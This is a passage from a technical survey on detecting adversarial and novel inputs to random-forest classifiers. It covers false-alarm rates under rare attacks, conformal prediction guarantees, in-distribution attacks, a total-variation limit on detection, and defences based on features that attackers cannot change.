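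Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss how an attacker could corrupt Maverick's reference set during training or interfere with the autoencoder's internal workings. They don't consider an attacker who changes only the message and tries to get past both models at once. Yang and colleagues had already warned that when a detector adds a second neural network, an attacker with full access could try to fool both models.

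Maverick may be harder to fool in this way than a detector that uses the features directly. Its autoencoder receives only leaf numbers, which change in jumps. An attacker therefore can't simply use the gradient of the autoencoder's error to choose how to change the features, although exact searches over tree ensembles don't need a gradient.

An attacker who knows the trees and has the training data can calculate an input's OC-score before submitting it. Even without trying to lower the score, the attacker could discard the attempts that the detector would flag and submit the rest. The reported AUCs describe the average attack, but this attacker needs only one that passes. Devos and colleagues expect better defences to lead to better counter-attacks.

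## How is the alarm threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

Real attacks are often rare, so a threshold that performs well in a balanced test can still overwhelm an operator with false alarms. Conformal prediction, which compares each new input with a set of held-out examples, can cap the false-alarm rate whatever model produces the scores. The cap applies only to ordinary inputs and doesn't determine how many attacks the detector catches.

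### Rare attacks

Suppose a forest receives one million inputs, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 ordinary inputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

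$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary input in 10,500.

This problem doesn't show up in a balanced test. With 2,000 attacks and 2,000 ordinary inputs, as in the OC-score experiments, the same detector would raise 1,900 real alarms and 20 false ones, a precision of 99%. It doesn't show up in the AUC either, because AUC is based on comparing one attack with one ordinary input, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. Suppose every attack scores above 99% of ordinary inputs but below the other 1%. The AUC is then 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags about 10,000 of the million inputs by mistake.

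*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with artificial data in which one class is 100 times as common as the other. The ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate and whose area is the AUC, looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many security uses.

Stefan Axelsson made the argument about rare attacks in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated its effect on staffing. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the network needs almost 37,000 analysts on duty at once. This is an extreme case because it treats every packet as a separate input. Erbacher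 accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector classifies whole sessions. But the problem also affects detectors in use. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that, on live data from many clients, raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later traced this to the rarity of attacks.

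Fewer false alarms can mean more missed attacks, so *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers should report both rates for the same detector, decision rule and test data. Arp and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold on the test data makes results look better than they will be in use, and they recommend using a separate validation set instead.

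### A cap on false alarms

Conformal prediction turns this use of withheld data into a guarantee. It starts with a nonconformity score, which is higher for stranger inputs. The bank scores *n* ordinary applicants whom it left out of training, called the calibration set. If *k* of them score at least as high as a new applicant, the new applicant's p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

Suppose 3 of 99 calibration applicants score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 4/100, or 0.04, so a bank that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag this applicant. If the new applicant is ordinary, each of the 100 places in the ranking is equally likely, so the chance of landing in the top five and being flagged is 5%, and ties can only lower that chance.

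This argument requires the new applicant and the calibration applicants to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. It doesn't require an accurate forest or a good score. The bank could even use OC-score, as long as its reference set excludes the calibration applicants, who would otherwise all score 0.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines what the guarantee does not cover. With *n* calibration applicants, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a bank with 99 can't set a false-alarm cap below 1% and still flag anyone. A cap of 0.0095% needs about 10,500 calibration applicants.

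The cap also holds only on average over the calibration sets the bank might have drawn. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 99 applicants and a cap of 5%, about one set in twenty gives a rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues propose larger, corrected p-values that keep the cap for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Raising the p-values also makes the detector miss more outliers.

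An operator who cares about precision can instead cap the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Given a cap α and the p-values of *m* new inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest p-value is at most *r*α/*m*, then flags the *r* inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. But detecting rare attacks this way requires a very large calibration set. To flag 100 of a million inputs with a cap of 10%, the procedure needs p-values of 0.00001 or less, which require roughly 100,000 calibration inputs.

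Tests of the method used isolation forests on seven datasets. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the cap was 20%. The table gives average results for a version of the procedure that also estimates how many inputs are ordinary.

| Dataset | Share of alarms that were false | Outliers detected |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Woodland types | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 17.6% |
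| Digits | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 67.9% |
| Network intrusions | 19.4% | 75.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 98.1% |

The false alarm rate never exceeded the cap by more than a fraction of a percentage point, while the detection rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. If the bank scored applicants at random, it could still keep false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of attacks.

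### Prediction sets

The bank can also use the same p-values to produce a set of plausible classes instead of a single answer. It tries each class in turn as the applicant's label, calculates a p-value for it, and keeps every class whose p-value is above α. If the new applicant is exchangeable with the calibration applicants, the set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α.

A simple nonconformity score for a forest is the share of trees that vote against a given class. The bank calculates this share for the true class of each of the 99 calibration applicants. Suppose 30 of them score at least 0.2, 10 score at least 0.4, 6 score at least 0.5 and 2 score at least 0.8. A new applicant with 80% of the votes for "repay" has a score of 0.2 for "repay" and 0.8 for "default", which gives p-values of 0.31 and 0.03. Another applicant, whose votes split evenly, has a p-value of 0.07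 for both classes.

| α | 80% vote "repay" | Votes split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | repay, default | repay, default |
| 0.05 | repay | repay, default |
| 0.10 | repay | none |
| 0.40 | none | none |

A bank might refer an applicant to a loan officer whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one class. At α = 0.10, this means referring any applicant for whom no class gets at least 60% of the votes. This is an ordinary reject option based on vote share, with the threshold set by conformal prediction.

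An empty set here results from an evenly split vote, though it can look like a sign of novelty. Meehinkong and Ponnoprat (2025) point out this weakness of the score in their paper on *coverforest*, a software package for conformal prediction with forests. Some ordinary applicants must get empty sets if the forest is much more accurate than α requires. For example, if the forest is right 98% of the time and α is 0.10, the threshold leaves out the true class for about 10% of ordinary applicants. The forest misclassifies only 2%, so roughly 8% get an empty set.

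Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by adding classes to the set, most likely first, until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. An ambiguous input then tends to get several classes instead of none. Neither score detects the mistyped income of 10,000, because every tree votes "repay" and the set contains only that class.

### Scores from votes and proximities

Devetyarov and Nouretdinov (2010), in *Prediction with Confidence Based on a Random Forest Classifier*, compared scores based on votes with one based on proximity. They added the new example to the training data with a candidate label, grew a forest and scored every example using only the trees that had not trained on it. This uses all the data, without withholding a calibration set, but requires a new forest for each candidate label of each new input.

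Their proximity score divides an example's proximity to its closest neighbours in other classes by its proximity to those in its own class. In a forest trained without them, applicant C, who combines a high income with a new job, has a proximity of 0.5 to everyone and so a score of 1 for either class. Ordinary applicants have a score of 0, so C would get an empty set. Applicant D, whose income is mistakenly entered as 70,000, would have the same scores as an ordinary high earner.

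The experiments used forests of 1,000 trees on ten datasets, most of them medical. For four of these datasets, the table shows how often the prediction set contained more than one class at α = 0.10. Lower figures mean more informative sets.

| Dataset | Forest votes | Forest proximity | Ordinary nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 16.0% | 16.0% | 44.6% |
| Breast cancer | 77.8% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
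| Gene activity in cancer patients | 0.0% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Sonar | 14.9% | 11.1% | 13.9% |

Both forest scores worked particularly well on noisy medical measurements, but neither was consistently better than the other. On the breast cancer data, the guarantee was valid, but the answers were usually too vague to use.

Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025) repeated part of this comparison on 72 datasets in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better. A proximity ratio like the one from 2010 scored 0.964, and a version that used RF-GAP proximities scored almost the same, at 0.965. The gap between the two largest class probabilities scored 0.929, and agreement across trees scored 0.730. Proximities were better on average at finding a forest's mistakes, but the study included no attacks.

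Later methods avoid growing a forest for every candidate label. The method Meehinkong and Ponnoprat call jackknife+-after-bootstrap trains one forest and compares a new input with each training example, using only the trees that did not train on that example. The guaranteed coverage falls from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, but actual coverage usually stays close to 1 − α. On a dataset of handwritten digits with α = 0.05, the prediction sets contained the correct digit 96.8% of the time and averaged 1.76 labels. *Conf-Gen* (2026) applies the conformal approach to the trees and guarantees that a selected group includes at least *k* trees that predict the correct class.

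### CSForest

Han, Xu and Guan (2024), in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, designed a forest whose empty sets are meant to indicate novelty. Their method, CSForest, trains on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs as well as the labelled data. It treats the whole batch as one extra class, so the trees learn both how the known classes differ from one another and how the batch differs from all of them. The ideal score for class *k* is

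$$s_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{f_{\text{new}}(x) + w\,f_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

where *f_k* is the density of class *k*, *f*_new and *f*_train are the densities of the new batch and the training data, and *w* is usually 1. An input that is common in the new batch but rare in class *k* gets a low score. CSForest estimates this score from the trees' predictions. Its p-value for a class is based on how many training examples of the class score no higher than the new input. The set keeps every class whose p-value is at least α, and is empty if none qualifies.

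Suppose the bank's records contain 100 repayers and 100 defaulters, and 50 applications in the new batch have incomes near 70,000 by mistake. The trees can now split between 80 and 70,000, which the trees of an ordinary forest cannot do. Everything above the split belongs to the new batch, so these applications score close to 0 for both classes. No training example scores that low, so both p-values are 1/101 and the prediction set is empty at α = 0.05.

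A lone mistyped income would probably go undetected. CSForest scores each new input using only trees that were not trained on it, and without other such incomes in the batch, none of those trees would split income at a value above 80. A single unusual attack could go undetected for the same reason. The method also has to be retrained on each batch, which makes it awkward for a bank that judges applications one at a time.

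For each known class, CSForest guarantees that the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − 2α. The guarantee holds under generalised label shift, which allows classes to become more or less common and new classes to appear, but requires the inputs within each known class to keep the same distribution. It still holds if a recession doubles the share of defaulters, as long as defaulters have the same mix of incomes and job histories as before. It may fail after an influx of farmers who repay, because this would change the distribution of inputs among repayers.

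In the main experiments, Han and colleagues trained on six classes of images and tested on those six plus four new ones, with 500 images per class. They converted the images into features with a pre-trained neural network. They also tested on network records with 15 new types of intrusion, and on chest X-rays where the new class was lung abnormalities caused by viruses. The table shows the share of test inputs whose set contained a wrong class at α = 0.05. For an input from a new class, any class in the set is wrong. BCOPS is an earlier method that also uses the new batch but sets aside half the data for calibration.

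| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Chest X-rays | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSForest | 9.1% | 26.6% | 56.6% | 0.01% |
| BCOPS | 23.7% | 38.1% | 57.6% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary forest's probabilities | 33.8% | 51.4% | 79.3% | 46.7% |
| Density of each class | 89.0% | 66.6% | 72.8% | 26.1% |

All four methods had similar coverage, leaving out the true class for 3% to about 6% of inputs from known classes. Using the new batch made the prediction sets much more precise, especially on network intrusions, although CSForest did poorly on X-rays.

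New classes made up 40% of the test images, far more than the share of attacks in most real traffic. When Han and colleagues reduced the batch to five digits per class, CSForest failed to give an empty set to about 60% of digits from new classes. They did not test a large batch with only a few outliers, which is what an operator looking for attacks usually has.

### Which guarantees survive an attack?

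An attacker who alters their own application doesn't change anyone else's. The following table applies only if the calibration set is clean and the remaining inputs are ordinary.

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Effect of altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the false-alarm rate | Ordinary inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set | Still holds |
| Cap on the share of alarms that are false | Ordinary inputs are also independent of one another | Still holds, even if the attacks are coordinated |
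| Prediction set contains the true class | The input is exchangeable with the calibration set | Fails for altered inputs |
| CSForest's set contains the true class | Each known class keeps the same distribution | Fails for altered inputs |

Suppose a likely defaulter alters an application so that 90% of the trees vote "repay". The score for "default" is 0.9, and at most 2 of the 99 calibration applicants score that high, so the p-value is at most 0.03. At α = 0.10, the prediction set contains only "repay". The guarantee assumed that a true defaulter's score was equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, but this applicant altered the application to get a score high enough for the bank to reject the correct label.

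The cap on false alarms still holds when there are attacks because it concerns only ordinary applicants, but it doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch. If attacks have exactly the same scores as ordinary applications, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 5% of attacks.

Attacks that enter the calibration set can make the detector even weaker. If 5 of the 99 calibration inputs are attacks with high scores, any new input that scores lower than all five has a p-value of at least 0.06, so the bank wouldn't flag it at a threshold of 0.05.

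### Conformal prediction for altered inputs

Recent work tries to restore coverage for altered inputs by assuming a limit on how far the attacker can move them. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the usual argument. Ordinary conformal prediction covers the true class of the unaltered input with probability at least 1 − α. If the set for the altered input contains every class in the original set, it has at least the same coverage.

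To build the larger set, the bank needs a bound on how much an alteration can change the score. In the loan example at α = 0.10, a class enters the ordinary set if it has at least 60% of the votes. Suppose an application gets 25% of its votes for "default", but a permitted change would raise this to 65%. The unaltered application could then have had "default" in its ordinary set, so the robust set must include it. If the robust set also includes "repay", the application goes to a loan officer. Including these additional classes limits how often an attack within the permitted distance can leave only the wrong class in the set.

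*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) instead applies a simulated attack to the calibration inputs. The strength of this attack controls coverage, and a suitable choice keeps coverage near its target over a range of real attack strengths. A real attack outside that range could still move coverage away from its target.

This approach is difficult to apply to random forests. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) calculates how far ordinary coverage can fall under attack, and the calculation is efficient for neural networks whose output can change only by a limited amount per unit of change in the input. A forest has no such limit, because a tiny change in the input can switch many votes at once. A robust prediction set would therefore often have to include both classes.

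*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two other ways to obtain a bound: randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to inputs before scoring them, and neural-network verification, which proves how far a network's output can change. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a similar algorithm for tree ensembles, which finds a guaranteed minimum for the input change needed to alter an ensemble's answer. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grows steeply with the depth and number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

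In principle, such a tool could supply the bound on vote share that a robust prediction set requires. However, a published conformal method that does this for random forests is hard to find, and Han and colleagues leave small adversarial changes to future work. For now, a forest's operator can cap false alarms on ordinary inputs but has no ready-made guarantee for altered inputs.

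## What happens when an attacker stays within the data distribution?

If the feature values of attacks follow the same distribution as those of ordinary inputs, no detector that uses only those features can tell the two apart. Most attacks don't match ordinary inputs so closely, and the size of the remaining difference limits how many a detector can catch. Researchers have built attacks that resemble real tabular data, but the main tests did not include random forests, and some allowed changes that an attacker could not make.

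### Three meanings of "within the distribution"

An input may count as ordinary if each of its feature values is common, if the combination of values is common, or if training examples of the predicted class often reach the same leaves. An in-distribution attack has a common combination of values.

These conditions don't always hold together. In the bank example, defaulters had low incomes and new jobs, and repayers had high incomes and long-held jobs.

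| Application | Each value common? | Combination common? | Leaves common for the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, new job; trees split on either feature | Yes | No | No |
| High income, new job; trees split only on income | Yes | No | Yes |
| Income mistyped as a thousand times too high, long-held job | No | No | Yes |
| Low income, new job; forest wrongly predicts "repay" | Yes | Yes | No |
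| Exact copy of a real repayer's figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To see how the fourth row can arise, suppose the records also include a few people with low incomes and new jobs who repaid. A tree that trains on one of them may build a small box around that person. A new applicant with similar figures might land in such boxes in 60 of 100 trees, so the forest predicts "repay". But the boxes surround different people in different trees. If the applicant shares at most 20 leaves with any one repayer, the OC-score is at least 80.

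The OC-score experiments included a similar case. Attacked inputs that ended just across a random forest's decision boundary got ordinary scores from local outlier factor and isolation forests, but they reached unusual sets of leaves in the random forest.

The result also depends on which data the detector uses for comparison. The low earner's figures are common among all applicants but rare among repayers. A novelty test that uses the whole training set would accept this applicant, while one that uses only examples of the predicted class might not.

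### Bad features or a bad model?

If an attack has exactly the same features as a harmless input, the forest must give both the same votes, the same leaves and the same novelty score. This happened, at least approximately, when attackers hid a malicious PDF inside a harmless one. Neither a better model nor more data with the same features can fix this, because the features don't distinguish the two inputs. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) calls attacks that overlap with legitimate data in this way "data nullification". The defender has to find new features and collect new training data, which is slow and expensive.

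The low earner who the forest predicts will repay is a different problem. The records contain many defaulters with almost the same figures, so there was enough information to predict a default. Larger leaves, another type of model or training on altered examples might correct the mistake. A simple check is to compare the forest's prediction with the labels of the nearest training examples.

An operator who has collected some attacks can also train a new model to separate them from the ordinary inputs they imitate. If the new model succeeds, the features contain a difference that the forest missed. If several good models do no better than chance, the features probably lack the information needed to tell the two apart. Either result applies only to the attacks collected so far, because a later attacker may imitate ordinary inputs more closely.

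### A limit on every detector

Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary inputs and *Q* the distribution of attacks. Whatever its method, a detector flags the inputs in some region *S* of the feature space. Its false-alarm rate *F* is the share of ordinary inputs in that region, *P*(*S*), and its detection rate *D* is the share of attacks there, *Q*(*S*). Therefore

$$D - F = Q(S) - P(S) \;\le\; \max_{A}\,\big[Q(A) - P(A)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|$$

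where *q*(*x*) and *p*(*x*) are the probabilities of the feature values *x* among attacks and ordinary inputs. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

The gap between the share of attacks flagged and the share of ordinary inputs flagged is largest when a detector flags every input that is more common among attacks than among ordinary inputs. Both distributions add up to 1, so the attacks' excess in that region equals their shortfall everywhere else. The largest gap, called the total variation distance, is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. A detector that flags some inputs at random cannot exceed this limit either, because its rates are averages of the rates for fixed regions.

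If the distance δ is 0.2 and the operator accepts 1% false alarms, the detector can catch at most 21% of attacks. With 5% false alarms, it can catch at most 25%. The AUC can't exceed 1 − (1 − δ)²/2, which is 0.68 here.

Even the best detector may fall far below these limits. It can catch 21% of attacks with 1% false alarms only if some region contains 21% of attacks and 1% of ordinary inputs. Suppose instead that attacks are over-represented in one broad region, which contains 50% of attacks and 30% of ordinary inputs, and that the two groups are indistinguishable within it. The distance is still 0.2, but the best detector with 1% false alarms catches only 1.7% of attacks.

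Replacing the features with leaves or votes can reduce the distance between two groups of inputs but can't increase it. In a forest that splits only on income, mistyped incomes of 10,000 reach the same leaves as those of ordinary high earners. The distance between these two groups is 1 in the original features but 0 in the leaves. Using both uncertainty and novelty scores can recover information that either would lose alone, but it can't make the distance larger than it is in the original features.

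The bound is only an upper limit on detection, so a poor detector may catch nothing even at a distance of 1. The bound also takes the attacks' distribution as given, so it doesn't show that an attacker can produce inputs this close to ordinary ones. For example, if the bank verifies every income, a low earner can't claim a high earner's income, and the distance may stay large whatever else the applicant changes.

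The bound also covers only one input at a time. If an attacker submits ten independent applications and the bank can link them, the distance between ten attacks and ten ordinary applications can be as high as 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. Account histories and other evidence outside the forest's features can help for the same reason.

### Attacks that resemble tabular data

Attacks on tabular data often produce records that don't fit the data's patterns. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies they reviewed considered whether altered records were feasible, for example whether values stayed within valid ranges. Only 11 considered whether the records looked plausible as a whole.

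*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model to produce altered records that resemble real ones. The model learns to compress and rebuild records, so its output tends to preserve the relations between features. The paper tests the attack on six datasets and three types of model: a standard neural network, a transformer for tables and a soft decision tree. None of these is a random forest. The soft decision tree is the closest, but it sends each input partly down both branches, so its output changes smoothly instead of jumping as a random forest's does.

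The table compares the attack on soft decision trees with a standard attack that changes the features directly. In-distribution success is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of altered records that are not outliers.

| Dataset | Standard attack: outliers | Standard attack: in-distribution success | Generated attack: outliers | Generated attack: in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
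| Income | 78.7% | 17.4% | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Phishing sites | 100% | 0% | 8.1% | 68.4% |
| German credit | 66.0% | 32.5% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Electricity prices | 0% | 61.8% | 4.5% | 84.8% |
| Pen-drawn digits | 0.2% | 84.8% | 4.5% | 51.4% |
| Woodland types | 100% | 0% | 32.9% | 62.4% |

The generated attack had higher in-distribution success on four datasets and lower on two. Across all three models, its in-distribution success ranged from 9.4% to 89.0%. It did worst on the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, too few to train the generative model well. The model reproduced only 74% of the categorical values correctly.

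These figures probably overstate how well the attacks blend in. He and colleagues measured each altered record's distance from the average record, adjusting for the spread and correlation of the data. They measured it in the generative model's compressed representation, where the attack itself tries to keep changes small. Distance from the average can also miss gaps in the data. In the bank's records, an applicant with an income of 50 and 7.5 years in the job would be exactly at the average, although nobody in the records is close to those figures.

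The cutoff for outliers may also be too high. The published formula compares a record's distance with a cutoff meant for the squared distance. For the electricity data, whose compressed representation has eight dimensions, the usual 95% cutoff is 15.5 for the squared distance, or 3.9 for the distance itself. If the code does the same as the formula, it would flag a record only when its distance was almost four times the correct cutoff. That would help explain why the standard attack produced no outliers on this dataset, when a correct test should flag about 5% of ordinary records.

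Multiplying the two rates adds another uncertainty. If half of the attacks succeed and half of the altered records are outliers, the formula estimates that 25% of attacks succeed without producing an outlier. The true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if every successful attack produces an outlier, to 50%, if none does.

He and colleagues did not check whether the true class had stayed the same, which is perhaps the most important gap. On the income data, the attack changed an average of 4.7 of 12 features. Someone whose education, occupation and working hours all change to those of a high earner may really be a high earner, in which case the model's new prediction would be correct. He and colleagues also did not restrict the attack to features that an attacker controls. Generated records can also violate known constraints on the data, and Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to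 99% of records from generative models did so.

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present a tool that gives less weight to unrealistic attacks. They demonstrated it on CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, and did not test a random forest. The model used four features to classify network traffic, with 99.7% accuracy. The table shows the share of 1,000 records whose predicted class changed, before and after the tool gave less weight to unrealistic records.

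| Attack | Prediction changed | After discount |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for images | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Designed for images, results converted to valid values | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Designed for tables | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The attack designed for images produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1, so a basic check would have caught it. The attack designed for tables changed most of the predictions without using such values. On a robustness scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73 under the most damaging unsuitable attacks and 13 under the most damaging suitable ones. Testing only with unrealistic attacks could therefore make a model seem much more robust than it is.

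However, "realistic" here means that a record has valid categories and lies within a set distance of the original. Silva and colleagues did not measure how common each altered record's combination of values was, and they left dependencies between features to future work. They did not check whether the altered traffic could still do harm. Their results show that valid-looking changes can defeat a boosted-tree model, but they don't show that those changes would pass a novelty test.

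### Attackers who gather more information

Sethi and colleagues tested whether a better-informed attacker produces fewer uncertain inputs. Their defender was an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each using a random half of the features. The attacker could submit inputs and see only whether the defender accepted them. A basic attacker used these answers only to find inputs the defender would accept. A more careful attacker also used them to avoid inputs on which the classifiers were likely to disagree.

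An attack counted as uncertain if the two classes' vote shares differed by at most 0.5. This is the same rule as an agreement threshold of 0.5 in mutual agreement analysis. The table shows the share of successful attacks that were uncertain.

| Dataset | Basic attacker | Careful attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 28% | 1% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 19% | 0.2% |
| Phishing sites | 62% | 19% |
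| Handwritten 0s and 8s | 73% | 22% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 66% | 16% |

On average, the share of attack inputs with uncertain predictions fell from 50% for the basic attacks to 12% for the careful ones, which still got past the classifier 99.9% of the time. This supports the idea that votes split when an input is only partly disguised. A rule that withheld uncertain predictions would have stopped about half of the basic attacks but only about one in eight of the careful ones.

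The experiment made the attacker's task easier than it often is in practice, because it counted any input the defender accepted as a success, whether or not that input could do harm. An attacker who has to keep a malicious program working has fewer choices. The experiment also used an ensemble of linear classifiers, which may respond differently from trees.

Sethi and colleagues also argue that strict novelty tests can backfire. They compared an ordinary classifier with one that accepts only inputs close to the legitimate training data. On artificial data with ten features, the strict classifier let through 4% of attacks and the ordinary one 99%. But none of the attacks that passed the strict classifier were uncertain, compared with 28% of those that passed the ordinary one, because the strict boundary had in effect pushed the attacker towards the legitimate data.

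Whether this is a bad trade depends on the data. If the operator withholds uncertain predictions, the ordinary classifier still lets through 71% of attacks on this dataset, compared with 4% for the strict classifier. On the mouse movements, the ordinary classifier lets through 85% and the strict one 88%. On artificial data with only two features, the strict classifier let through 56% and the ordinary one 13%. Sethi and colleagues were more concerned with recovery, since attacks that look like legitimate data are hard to notice and make it hard to train a replacement.

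### Adaptive tests of neural networks

Early research on neural networks gives reason for caution about detectors tested only against attackers who did not know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of altered images from seven recent papers. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew its training method but not its parameters or exact training data.

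Attackers who targeted the ten detectors defeated all of them. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against a strong attacker who did not know a detector was in use.

Two of the detectors were trained on examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, they caught at least 98% of new attacks by an attacker unaware of them. An attacker with full knowledge evaded both every time, and on average had to change the image only about 10% more than without a detector.

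Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious adaptive attack on a detector often made it look much more robust than it was. A detector that survives one adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a better one.

These attacks relied on the smooth outputs of neural networks, so the results don't show that OC-score or any other forest detector would fail. They do show that a high detection rate against attackers unaware of the detector is weak evidence of security. Few studies of tabular data have tested attacks against detectors. Only 19 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed tested an attack against any defence, and just one of those defences was a detector.

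### Is detection easier than classification?

In 2021, Florian Tramèr proved that detecting altered inputs is closely related to classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't need to know the right answer. If a model with a detector can withstand changes up to a distance ε, it is possible to build a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2 without rejecting any inputs.

Suppose that a model accepts an ordinary input *x* and classifies it correctly, and that for every input within ε of *x*, it either gives the correct class or rejects the input. An attacker moves *x* to a point *z* no more than ε/2 away. The new classifier searches the points within ε/2 of *z* until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns the model's answer for that point.

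The search always succeeds, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *z* and the detector accepts it. If the search finds some other point *w* first, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x, w) \le d(x, z) + d(z, w) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The model accepts *w*, which is within ε of *x*, so its answer for *w* must be correct. The new classifier is therefore correct at *z*. For example, if the bank's detector could withstand any misstatement of income up to £10,000, the bank could build a classifier that withstands misstatements up to £5,000 and always gives an answer.

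The search may take far too long to be practical, which is why detection is only *nearly* as hard as classification. If a forest's detector uses only leaves, the search is finite, because all points with the same output configuration get the same result. An exact solver could in principle check the configurations within reach, but there can be an enormous number of them.

This result helps check ambitious claims. If a detector appears to withstand large changes on data where nobody has built a classifier that withstands changes half as large, the most likely explanation is that the test attacks were too weak. But the result doesn't apply to detectors meant only to catch most attacks of a known kind, or to detect unfamiliar inputs that nobody has altered.

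The proof also assumes that changes can go in both directions. Suppose applicants can overstate their time in the job but never understate it. The search has to cover lower values to be sure of including the original application, but it may then find a point below the original. The detector's guarantee doesn't cover that point, because the attacker could not have reached it. Robust detection may therefore be easier than robust classification when the attacker can change values in only one direction.

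### Limits on what attackers can change

The defenders' strongest reply to the total variation bound is that attackers are limited in what they can change. If an attacker can't change a feature that differs between attacks and ordinary inputs, the total variation distance between the two can't fall to zero. Changing the other features may make the attack easier to detect, because the fixed and altered values form an unusual combination.

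The best evidence comes from Zaro's exact search on network traffic, which found that almost no attack flows could evade the forest within the limits tested. An exact search doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so its result is stronger evidence than the failure of any particular attack. But the result applies to only one forest and one list of changeable features. In the study of phishing detectors, attackers could easily change influential features, so the limits gave little protection.

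Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a network traffic detector that also uses these limits directly, by combining three models. The first examines features that an attacker can change, the second features that depend on those, and the third features that an attacker can't change. An attacker who disguises the changeable features still has to get past the third model, which ignores them. The design depends on sorting the features correctly, because the third model would be weaker if an attacker could change any feature it uses.

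### Features tied to the harmful behaviour

Some features are hard to change because the attack needs them. Malware controlled through a remote server must communicate with it, so a feature that captures this communication can separate the malware from harmless software even if the rest is well disguised. For the same reason, it helps to unpack a PDF's embedded files before scoring it, so that the forest gets the features of the content that does the harm.

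Relying only on features that are hard to change can make a detector perform worse on unaltered traffic. In *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2019) trained forests to detect traffic from botnets (networks of infected computers). They then removed four features that an attacker could easily increase: a connection's duration, its number of packets, and the bytes sent in each direction. The table shows the effect on unaltered traffic, averaged over six botnet families.

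| | All features | Four features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were real | 97.7% | 85.0% |
| Share of botnet traffic detected | 96.8% | 89.7% |

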